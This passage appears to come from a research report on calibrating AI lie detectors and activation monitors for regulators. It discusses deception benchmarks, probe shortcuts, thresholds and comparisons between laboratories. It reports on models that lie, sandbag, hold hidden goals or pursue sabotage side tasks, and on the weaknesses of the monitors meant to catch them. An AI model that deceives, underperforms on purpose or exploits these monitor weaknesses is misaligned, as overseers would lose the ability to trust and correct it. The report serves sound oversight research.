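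The 0.94 is also less impressive than it looks. At a threshold that flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies. And the dataset contains a shortcut, because 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies do. A detector that flags every denial has a recall of 89.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.75%. For a detector with only two possible scores,

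AUROC = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

which gives (0.899 + 0.9325) / 2, or 0.916, without any activations at all.

Al Zami and colleagues removed the shortcut by comparing 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all used exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They built a direction from questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated the lies from the honest replies with an AUROC of 0.793. The baseline for comparison is 0.733, the upper end of the range covering 95% of 1,000 random directions, rather than 0.5. Random directions can score this high because the lies and the honest replies answer different questions. The new direction also beat the random range on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where the researchers had only 34 lies. A probe may therefore be able to detect what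 a model knows, but the evidence is modest.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* found the same weakness in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. It added fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to the training data and tried seven kinds of probe at two depths. On the dataset of denied knowledge about hazardous topics, logistic regression had AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.13. A probe trained on half of that dataset and tested on the other half reached 0.94 and 0.95, although it could have learned the dataset's wording as well as its lies.

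A language model reading the transcript was the strongest detector overall on Liars' Bench, but even it could not detect these denials. The benchmark's labels also need checking, since Cooney and colleagues report errors in its harm-pressure setting, where models answer hazardous questions.

### FIBS and knowing falsehoods

The largest collection of labelled falsehoods so far is FIBS, which Hollinsworth and colleagues released in October 2026. It has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They avoided judging intent and looked for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that a model believes to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

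1. The conversation clearly establishes it, for example through a tool's output.
2. The model says it in a neutral setting and contradicts it only after researchers add an incentive to do so.
3. The model's training required it to absorb the belief.

FIBS relies on falsehoods that people can check against the transcript or well-known facts, so the same label can apply to any competent model. These falsehoods are therefore the closest equivalent to a reference weight. In a typical item, a user asks whether the model's previous answer was accurate, and the model replies "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing the word.

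Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. They checked the labels against Claude Fable 5's verdicts, so the estimate would miss any errors that Claude shares with the original labels. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include reasoning, and most are simpler than real deployments. Nearly all the models they tested were also processing text generated by other models.

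Despite this, probes trained on FIBS worked well on agents that carried out a hidden side task. On Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of this agent's steps than Kimi K3 did by reading its actions, though the researchers set each threshold on the test data. Performance was still improving with more training data when they reached the full set.

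The sabotage labels have limits too. They come from staged cases in which the agents were instructed to pursue the side task. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked the first step that served the side task, and every later step in the run counted as positive, including harmless ones. This labeling suits a probe that detects whether the agent has done anything wrong so far, but it would penalize a monitor that scores each action separately.

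The least artificial test of unspoken beliefs used false answers that Chinese models gave to 90 politically sensitive questions, a behaviour produced by the models' developers rather than the researchers. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all models except the smallest. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers, and the researchers discarded answers with uncertain labels. The labels show whether the answers were false, but they don't show whether the models believed otherwise.

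In the hidden-goal tests, it is hard to tell a bad monitor from a bad label. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that their probe did poorly on the model trained to underperform in mathematics because the model may not have believed it had this goal when asked. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. But Cooney and colleagues had found that such models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar mathematics questions. Both could be right if the belief is active while the model does mathematics but not when it is asked about its goal. A regulator still could not accept this explanation after a failed test, because vendors could use it to excuse almost any missed lie. The test's organizers would have to establish in advance that the model holds the belief in the context they test.

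### Aletheia's Quest as a proficiency test

*Aletheia's Quest* (Cadenza Labs and NDIF, 2026) describes a competition held in July 2026 that is the closest thing to a proficiency test for lie detectors. Researchers at Cadenza Labs also wrote Liars' Bench, and NDIF lets researchers study the internals of large open models remotely.

Nine independent teams prepared the data. Black-box competitors could read conversations, question the suspect model and use a smaller judge model. White-box competitors could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. The organizers planned to run every entry themselves and rank entries by average AUROC on held-out datasets, which eventually numbered ten. EleutherAI, which competed, reports that 30 teams signed up and 19 submitted an entry.

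During the competition, a public leaderboard showed scores on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The organizers' text judge averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on Iris, so that set could hardly separate good detectors from one another. The same judge scored 0.56 on Notus. EleutherAI raised the average over both sets to 0.926 without model internals and 0.945 with them, and another team overtook it on the last day.

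The black-box and white-box tracks did not cleanly separate methods that use text from methods that use a model's internals. EleutherAI's white-box entry was mostly its black-box method. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* used activations from the judge model rather than the suspect model, so its score reflects how the judge represents the conversation. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winner on the held-out white-box data scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

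Small choices had large effects on rank. Al Zami and colleagues tested their main detector on eight of the ten held-out datasets. It would have placed 7th of 30 entries with the suspect models' reasoning and 16th without it. The organizers of a proficiency test would need to standardize such choices before they could attribute a difference in results to a laboratory.

The competition was also designed to rank detection methods, whereas a proficiency test checks whether laboratories that measure the same thing get acceptable results. A proficiency test for monitors would require several laboratories to run one specified monitor on the same model and compare their scores. Each response in the competition was labeled as a lie or as honest, and the published rules give no uncertainty for these labels. AUROC also leaves out the alarm threshold, on which live readings depend. The suspects were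 open models and versions of them that people had prompted or trained to lie, so success is weak evidence that a method would detect undirected lies in a commercial product. Finally, HbA1c surveys get much of their value from being repeated, and this competition has run only once.

### Shortcuts in the test items

Even when a test's labels are correct, a monitor can pass by detecting something that merely correlates with them. In one audit, a researcher trained a probe to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, but it fell to 0.50 when the researcher removed a single tag from the prompts. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length barely changed it.

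The researcher concluded that the probe was tracking the prompt's text. That is plausible, but the drop to 0.50 doesn't prove it, because the tag was also how the model could tell it was being monitored. A genuine detector of that belief would also have dropped to 0.50 without the tag, so the test items could not separate the two explanations. Better items would convey monitoring in many ways and include the tag in conversations where it meant something else.

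Tests for harmful requests have had the same weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts. On familiar data, a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate.

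Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each prompt while keeping its form. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The table shows how often the probes correctly classified the original prompts, which are harmful, and the other two versions, which are harmless.

| Model | Original AdvBench prompts | Harmless content, same form | Harmless content, reworded |
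|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged roughly three quarters of the harmless requests that kept the original form, but far fewer once those requests were reworded. The probes had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased in those datasets. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

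These results don't show that all probes fail. Wang and colleagues' main experiments used only the last token at the last layer, and Alpman and Altun's probes later caught most unsafe prompts on XSTest while rarely flagging similar harmless ones. But a regulator that had used only the familiar datasets would have given a nearly perfect score to a probe that detected phrasing.

Deception probes can also learn features of their training scenario. Yoo and Skapars trained one on role play and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Its AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging. Restricting the role-play probe to the parts of the activations that another model had judged likely to generalize raised its AUROC to 0.662.

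### Requirements for a usable reference set

**Independent labels.** The people who label the cases should not build the monitors, and they should rely on evidence that the monitors don't use. Otherwise the labels can favour one monitor, as they favoured the chain-of-thought judge in Cooney and colleagues' tests. If a language model helps with labelling, people should check a sample of the labels. Ambiguous cases should stay in the set and be marked as ambiguous.

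The reference set should elicit lies in several ways. Its core should be statements that the transcript shows to be false, because anyone can verify those labels. It also needs lies told under pressure, lies from model organisms whose beliefs researchers have tested in other tasks, and lies that nobody planted, such as the political ones. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that detectors trained on some lies barely beat suitably prompted models without that training when tested on unfamiliar lies. Results should therefore appear separately for each kind of lie. Within each kind, honest and deceptive cases should match in wording and length as far as possible.

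Running several different monitors on every part of the set would also test commutability. If the monitors rank differently on staged lies than on unstaged ones, the staged lies can't serve as the reference for ordinary use.

FIBS and the data for the eleven-gate contract are public, so a regulator would need its own test prompts and should keep them secret until the day of the test. If the vendor's model has to write the replies, the vendor will see the prompts, so each round needs new ones. The labels then have to be based on the new replies, which makes this kind of test slower than scoring stored transcripts.

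Label errors limit what a test can show. If 0.74% of the cases labelled honest were really lies, a perfect monitor would flag them and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.74%, so the test could not confirm that a monitor met a limit of 0.1%. Organizers should publish an estimated label error rate for each kind of case, based on repeated labelling by separate groups, and use the most carefully checked cases to test low false-alarm rates.

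A reference set should have an expiry date because it can become less useful even if it stays secret. Larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer political falsehoods, so the same prompts may eventually yield too few lies to test a monitor. Iris was nearly solved before the competition began. A one-year limit, like the one on an HbA1c certificate, would be a reasonable start. The set should expire sooner if its items leak, if a simple text classifier can solve it, or if the labels depend on beliefs that a new model no longer holds.

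## How to calibrate monitors and compare results between laboratories

Two laboratories can test a monitor on the same labelled cases and still report different figures if they read different layers, run the model in different number formats or choose the threshold by different rules. A calibration protocol fixes these choices in advance, but activation monitors don't appear to have a standard one yet. The protocol below combines steps that experiments support with steps that are only proposals.

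| Step | What the laboratory does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specify the measurement | Writes down the property, the layer, the tokens the monitor reads and the serving set-up (hardware, number format and batch size) | Experiments show that these choices can change results |
| 2. Measure a reference model | Runs a published monitor on an open-weight model and compares the scores with agreed values | Proposal |
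| 3. Set the threshold | Chooses it on harmless conversations like those the monitor will face | Experiments with probes for harmful requests |
| 4. Test on sealed items | Measures recall and the false-alarm rate on labelled cases that nobody could tune the monitor to | Routine in other fields, but tried only in a competition for lie detectors |
| 5. Report uncertainty | Gives an interval for each rate and explains what it covers | Routine in metrology, a proposal for monitors |
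| 6. Repeat | Runs steps 2 to 5 again when the model, monitor or serving set-up changes | Experiments show that updates degrade monitors, but the schedule is a proposal |

### How batch size and number format change readings

A vendor's servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the servers are. The batch size can affect the activations because computers round as they add, and it can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4 at each step and rounds it to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

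The number format determines how coarse the rounding is. Float32 uses 32 bits for each number, while float16 and bfloat16 use 16. Bfloat16 can hold much larger numbers than float16 but keeps fewer digits.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) measured how often probe verdicts change when batch size and number format vary. Khatri trained 768 probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using batches of 4 and one number format. The probes judged whether film reviews were positive and whether text messages were spam. Khatri then applied them to activations from batches of 4, 8 and 16 in all three number formats and counted how many verdicts changed between two runs on the same text. The table lists texts separately by whether the two runs went on to generate the same tokens.

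| Token the probe read | Verdicts changed, all texts | Same generated tokens | Different generated tokens | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

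At the end of the prompt, when both runs had processed identical text, only 0.076% of verdicts changed (about one in 1,300). Almost all the later changes come from texts where the two runs had begun to generate different words. Khatri's models always generated the most probable token. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and all the text that follows depends on which one is generated. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and by the 20th token the runs differed for 25%. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed.

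Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy because they nearly cancelled out. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts switched from negative to positive and 6,813 switched the other way. Suppose a probe judges 900 of 1,000 messages correctly. In a second run, 15 correct verdicts become wrong and 12 wrong ones become correct. Accuracy falls only from 90.0% to 89.7%, although 27 verdicts, or 2.7%, have changed. In Khatri's data, the share of changed verdicts was about two times the change in accuracy at the prompt and nine times the change in accuracy at the 20th token.

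A regulator that only wants an overall rate can tolerate changes in individual verdicts. These changes matter more if an alarm blocks a reply, or if an auditor tries to reproduce the alarm on a particular conversation. They also matter when laboratories check each other's work, since two faulty set-ups can have the same accuracy. Laboratories should therefore report the share of cases on which their verdicts agree, as Khatri recommends.

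In float16, Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. As a result, every activation at three of the four depths Khatri recorded, and every output score, came out as "not a number". A protocol should require laboratories to check for such values and reject any run that contains them.

Float32 avoided the problem. Changing only the batch size changed none of the 201,960 verdicts. But float32 takes twice the memory of the other formats, and Khatri had to move the two larger models to a bigger GPU to use it. Also, if a vendor serves its model in bfloat16, an audit in float32 would test a slightly different set-up from the one its customers use.

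For comparisons between laboratories, it is probably better to store the generated text once and have every laboratory run the monitor on the stored copy. They then all use the same text, and the vendor doesn't have to change its live service.

A regulator could not adopt Khatri's figures as a tolerance as they stand. The study used film reviews and spam, which are easy to classify, while safety monitors usually have strict thresholds with harder cases close to them. Its batches of 16 are also small for a commercial service. Khatri trained each probe only once, so the study can't show whether changing the batch size matters more or less than retraining the probe.

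### What a reference model can check

In the second step, every laboratory would download the same open-weight model, monitor and stored transcripts, and report a score for each transcript. The scores should differ only by rounding. If two laboratories disagree on 3% of verdicts, one of them has probably read the wrong layer or used a different chat template.

A laboratory could repeat this check before each session, as HbA1c laboratories measure control samples in every run, to find faults in its own software before measuring a vendor's model. It should also repeat the check after any change of batch size, number format or hardware, even if the model's weights stay the same. In Gemma-3-4B, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations slightly more than switching from float32 to bfloat16 did, so recording the number format alone is not enough.

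Testing a monitor on a reference model only shows that the laboratory has set up its equipment correctly. The laboratory still has to set the threshold and measure recall on each vendor's model, because the same monitor can perform differently on different models. For example, a deception monitor with a recall of 90% on an open model might have a recall of 60% on a vendor's model.

### Why thresholds do not travel

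A monitor can rank unfamiliar texts perfectly and still raise too many false alarms. Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3 and three harmful ones score 4, 5 and 6, so a threshold of 3.5 separates them. If every score is 3 points higher on another vendor's traffic, the harmful prompts still score above the harmless ones and the AUROC is still 1.0, but the old threshold flags all six prompts.

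Alpman and Altun found a large effect of this kind on XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. They set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from another dataset, which was built for detecting malicious instructions hidden in prompts. At that threshold, a transferred probe flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. Transfer was not the main reason, because probes trained on the target models flagged 27%. Both kinds of probe still ranked the prompts well.

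Setting the threshold on XSTest's own safe prompts fixed the problem. Alpman and Altun randomly split the 250 safe prompts in half, set the threshold on one half, and measured false alarms on the other. They repeated this 100 times. The table gives typical results for transferred probes.

| Target false-alarm rate | Typical rate on the other half | Rate exceeded in 1 split out of 20 | Recall on unsafe prompts |
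|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 69.9% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 10.2% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 17.1% | 89.5% |

A good monitor has higher recall than a bad one at the target false-alarm rate. Meeting that rate on average doesn't show that a monitor is good. Even random scores would meet it, because both halves are random samples of the same prompts.

The third column shows how uncertain a threshold is when it is set from 125 prompts, although part of the spread comes from testing on the other half, which was equally small. Bilson and colleagues point out that metrology's standard guidance on pass-or-fail decisions leaves out this kind of uncertainty. The guidance assumes a fixed limit, such as a maximum concentration of mercury in water, whereas classifier developers often estimate the limit from data.

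The protocol also needs to state the rule for choosing the threshold. With 125 harmless prompts, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the one or two highest-scoring prompts. Alpman and Altun tried a more cautious rule that keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below the target. At the 1% target, recall was 47.7% under this rule and 69.9% under the ordinary one. Two laboratories using the same probe, prompts and target could therefore report these different figures if they chose their thresholds by different rules.

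If a monitor raises no alarms on n harmless conversations, a laboratory can be 95% confident that the monitor's false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. A laboratory therefore needs about 300 harmless conversations without an alarm to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

If vendors set their thresholds on their own traffic, a regulator should compare their recall on sealed items and the number of alarms that turn out to be real, rather than their alarm rates. Vendors that each choose a threshold that flags 0.1% of their traffic will all report an alarm rate of about 0.1%, however often their models deceive people. This could explain the regulator's two reports of 0.1%. Recall and the number of real alarms can still differ between vendors when thresholds are set this way.

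### Rare cases and false alarms

The rarer a behaviour is, the larger the share of a monitor's alerts that are false. Suppose a vendor handles 10 million conversations, 100 of which contain the behaviour its monitor is meant to detect. If the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will correctly flag about 90 conversations and wrongly flag about 100,000.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
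- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

About one alarm in 1,100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%. To confirm a rate that low, the laboratory would need more than 300,000 harmless conversations without an alarm.

Alarm counts are even less useful for comparing vendors. If a second vendor had the same traffic and an identical monitor but twice as many true cases, it would have 180 true alarms instead of 90, and its total would be about 100,180 instead of 100,090. Chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by several hundred, so the regulator couldn't tell which model was worse.

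In principle, a regulator could correct for false alarms. If a is the alarm rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the recall, the true rate of the behaviour is

p = (a − f) / (r − f)

For the first vendor, a is 1.00089%, and the formula correctly returns 0.001%, or 100 cases in 10 million. But this requires knowing f very precisely. If the laboratory had measured f as 0.99% instead of 1%, the formula would add about 1,100 cases that don't exist. For a behaviour found in 5% of conversations, the same error would change the estimate by only about 0.2%. The correction can therefore work for common behaviours such as sycophancy, but not for rare ones.

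For rare behaviours, people have to check the alarms. If reviewers confirm 90 cases among the alarms and the monitor's recall is 90%, the vendor had about 100 cases. But reviewing 100,000 alarms would take a lot of work, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about one real case. A vendor would probably need a slower, more accurate monitor to narrow down the alarms first, and the laboratory would then have to measure the recall of the two monitors together.

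### Separating differences between laboratories from differences between models

Before comparing how often different models deceive, a regulator should test whether the method is reliable by having several laboratories measure the same model. One laboratory could then measure several models for the comparison. Without the first test, the regulator can't tell whether another laboratory would have ranked them the same way.

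ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) sets out the basic way to check a method. Each laboratory measures the same thing several times, and a statistician splits the variance of the results into two parts:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Here s_r² is the repeatability variance, which describes how much one laboratory's results vary when it repeats the measurement. The between-laboratory variance, s_L², describes how much results differ between laboratories once that scatter is removed. Their sum, s_R², is the reproducibility variance.

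Suppose three laboratories each measure a monitor's recall twice:

| Laboratory | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Each pair of runs has a variance of 0.0002, so s_r² is 0.0002. The three averages have a variance of 0.0009. Repeatability contributes 0.0001 of this, half of s_r², because each average covers two runs. That leaves 0.0008 for s_L². The reproducibility variance, s_r² + s_L², is 0.0010, and 80% of it comes from differences between laboratories.

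Increasing the number of runs per laboratory from two to ten would reduce the variance of a laboratory's average only from 0.0009 to 0.00082, because more runs don't reduce the differences between laboratories. The laboratories would do better to find out why B's results are low.

A protocol also has to define what counts as a repeat. Scoring the same stored transcripts twice gives a repeatability variance (s_r²) close to zero, which makes a method look far steadier than it is. If the model writes new replies or the laboratory retrains the monitor each time, s_r² includes that variation too.

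A laboratory can still compare models correctly if its measurement error is the same for all of them, such as when it measures every model's recall as 5 points too low. The comparison is wrong if the error varies by model, for example because the laboratory's chat template suits one model better than another. Detecting such an error requires several laboratories to measure several models.

### Scoring a laboratory against a reference value

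Proficiency tests usually summarize a laboratory's result with a z-score or an E_n number. The z-score is

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread that the organizers consider acceptable. The E_n number replaces σ with the uncertainties of the two values:

E_n = (x − X) / √(U_x² + U_X²)

U is the expanded uncertainty, usually twice the standard uncertainty, which gives an interval with roughly 95% coverage. Eurachem, a European network for the quality of chemical measurements, summarizes how to interpret these scores under the international standard for proficiency testing. A z-score is acceptable if its absolute value is at most 2, a warning if it is between 2 and 3, and unacceptable if it is 3 or more. An E_n number passes if its absolute value is below 1.

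Suppose the reference recall of a monitor is 0.90, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.02, and a laboratory measures 0.82 on 400 positive cases. The standard uncertainty from having only 400 cases is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400) = 0.0192, so the expanded uncertainty is 0.0384. Then

E_n = (0.82 − 0.90) / √(0.0384² + 0.02²) = −0.08 / 0.0433 ≈ −1.8

The laboratory fails, and the minus sign means its result is too low. It should then look for the cause, perhaps by comparing its scores on the reference model with the agreed scores.

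With only 50 positive cases, the same recall of 0.82 would give an E_n of about −0.7, and the laboratory would pass. A laboratory can therefore improve its E_n by testing fewer positive cases. Doing so doesn't improve the z-score, but the z-score depends on the organizers' choice of σ. A σ of 0.03 gives the laboratory a score of −2.7, which is a warning, while a σ of 0.05 gives −1.6, which is acceptable. Organizers could prevent both problems by fixing σ in advance and requiring a minimum number of positive cases.

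The E_n formula also assumes that the two values have independent errors. If the reference value comes from the same 400 cases, both results depend on how hard those cases are, and the formula overstates the uncertainty of the difference. The organizers should then compare verdicts case by case. The calculation leaves out errors in the labels and in the threshold, so a laboratory that includes them must report a larger uncertainty.

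### What government institutes found when they tested together

Government AI institutes have already run several such comparisons. They tested models' outputs rather than activations, but many of the causes of disagreement would also affect monitors.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results differed by more than 5 percentage points, even though the American and Singaporean teams gave the model the same worked examples. The institutes shared their code and output logs and traced the differences to how they extracted answers from the model's replies and the limits they set on reply length. After they corrected for this, Singapore's result rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

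The British result of 94.8 ± 0.6% and the American result of 96.4 ± 0.5% still differed. These margins match one standard error for the benchmark's 1,319 test questions, so the expanded uncertainties are twice as large, about 1.2 and 1.0 points. E_n is therefore 1.6 / √(1.2² + 1.0²), or about 1.0, which is right at the limit. Laboratories should state which kind of margin they report, because a reader who mistook these for expanded uncertainties would get an E_n of 2.0, a clear failure.

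On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts and got scores of 73.3%, 77.5% and 82.7%. The American team scored highest, after spending extra time on its prompt and letting the model reason before answering. The three scores measure different things, because the American result depends partly on how well the team drew out the model's ability. The same problem arises with monitors if one laboratory tunes its probe for longer than another.

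*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise involving institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. In its cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and European teams first ran two open models with identical settings, then changed one setting at a time. This would be a sensible way to calibrate monitors too, since it shows which settings a protocol has to fix. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, clearly lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's. Repeating each task up to five times reduced the uncertainty, but going from five to ten repeats reduced it little further.

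The exercise also revealed faults in the test environment. Keyword searches found signs of them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults that affect models unequally can distort a comparison even when every laboratory uses the same test.

Labels varied too. In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, human annotators disagreed with one AI judge on 15% to 36% of cases and with the other on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. Some annotators were also more likely than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. The rates exclude these cases, so two laboratories can calculate recall from different sets of cases without noticing.

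The most relevant comparison for monitors is in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The Singaporean and Korean institutes tested the same three AI agents on the same 12 scenarios, with the same scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own software for running the tests. The table covers the six scenarios that Singapore designed, with 60 runs per agent at each institute. A run counted as fully correct or fully safe if it met every criterion of that kind.

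| Agent | Fully correct, Singapore | Fully correct, Korea | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

Agent B had the most fully correct runs in Singapore and the fewest in Korea. A gap as large as the one between 58.3% and 35.0%, with 60 runs each, would rarely arise by chance. Both institutes found B by far the safest, but they ranked A and C in opposite orders. A regulator relying on only one institute could have trusted the large difference in safety but not the smaller ones, and would have had no way to tell which differences were reliable.

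Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even when the institutes try to align their tests. They can't say which difference was responsible, because the institutes deliberately varied several things at once to observe the same problem under different conditions. These included the limit on a run's length and the way a simulated user talked to the agent. A proficiency test would have to change one thing at a time to identify the cause.

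The AI judge did much better than the judges in the earlier exercise. It agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of the criteria they checked in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The institutes had broken each judgement into narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password that lets software access a service). The tasks and judges also differed between the two exercises, so the questions may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a reference set for monitors could include this kind of question with little extra work.

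The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, including the European Union and the United States. The network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), includes guidance on running evaluations, tracking results and debugging. The institutes could add activation monitors to their next exercise fairly easily, since they already run open models. They would only need to agree on a published probe and a few thousand stored transcripts, then compare their scores on each transcript. This would give the first estimate of how much of the variation in a monitor's readings comes from differences between laboratories.

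## What access each approach needs and what the law provides

A regulator can follow a calibration protocol only if vendors provide the readings. What they would have to provide depends on the approach and on whether the regulator wants a single audit or a live monitor.

| Approach | Outputs | Activations on chosen texts | Activations on live traffic | Weights or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
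| One monitor for every model | At each test, if labels depend on behaviour | Once, then after each update | Continuously, for a live monitor | Not needed |
| Common test for vendors' monitors | At each test | Stay with the vendor | Stay with the vendor | Not needed |
| A monitor built for each model | At each audit | At each audit | Continuously, for a live monitor | At each audit, for some tools |
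| Outputs only | At each audit, or continuously | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Auditors need the deepest access to build activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, because both start from copies of the model. They would need either the weights or a service that trains the copies on the vendor's computers. Blind trials with hidden behaviours also require fine-tuning. A shared test requires much less access, since the vendor can run its own monitor on the conversations and return one score per conversation.

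Even a live monitor can run without activations leaving the vendor's computers, but a regulator that receives only scores or alarm counts has to trust that they are accurate.

### How much access a lie detector needs

Auditors usually argue about access alone, but more data or computing power might make up for less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by varying all three at once. In each of three tasks, they used a small neural network to do the auditor's work. They call it a probe, though it is more complex than a single weighted sum.

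The researchers trained a probe 64 times for each combination of access, data and compute, and compared the scores. Access started with the audited model's outputs and expanded one internal layer at a time, beginning with the layer closest to the output. Data was the number of queries or transcripts, and compute was the number of parameters in the probe. If two combinations score equally well, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

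| Task | Models audited | Data | Probe parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More data and a larger probe |
| Detect swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | Deeper access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | The layer closest to the output |

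The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A classifier that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. Deeper access reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and such an audit may not need access to a model's internals.

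In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose the other input so that the prediction changed but still looked plausible. With predictions alone, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. The classifier's raw score added 0.08, the layer closest to the output added 0.06, and the layer closest to the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Adding queries stopped helping at around 100 per model.

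The lie-detection task is the closest to the regulator's problem. It used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and transcripts from Liars' Bench in which a system prompt told the model to answer honestly or to deceive. Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. AUROC averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer. Thirty times as much data therefore did not make up for the missing layer. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

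Full access helped more on Mistral than on Gemma. With only the reply text, AUROC was 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access added 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. On Mistral, the probe also kept improving as it received deeper layers. A regulator that tested only Gemma could therefore require too little access for Mistral.

Access helped much less with unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on instructed lies but 0.67 on other kinds. When models lied by changing a multiple-choice answer under pressure, probes did best with a short summary of the model's token probabilities and got worse as they received internal layers. With 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Once probes could read internal layers, more training transcripts also tended to hurt performance on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues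 suggest that the extra information let probes learn details of instructed lies, perhaps including traces of the system prompt.

The gain of 0.13 doesn't show how much activations would add to a good text monitor. The probes received the text only as compressed token counts, which discard word order, so a language model reading the transcript might have left less room for improvement. The study also doesn't show that the last layer is the best one to request. Goyal and colleagues always combined each layer with the ones before it, so they never tested a probe that read only a middle layer, as many successful probes do.

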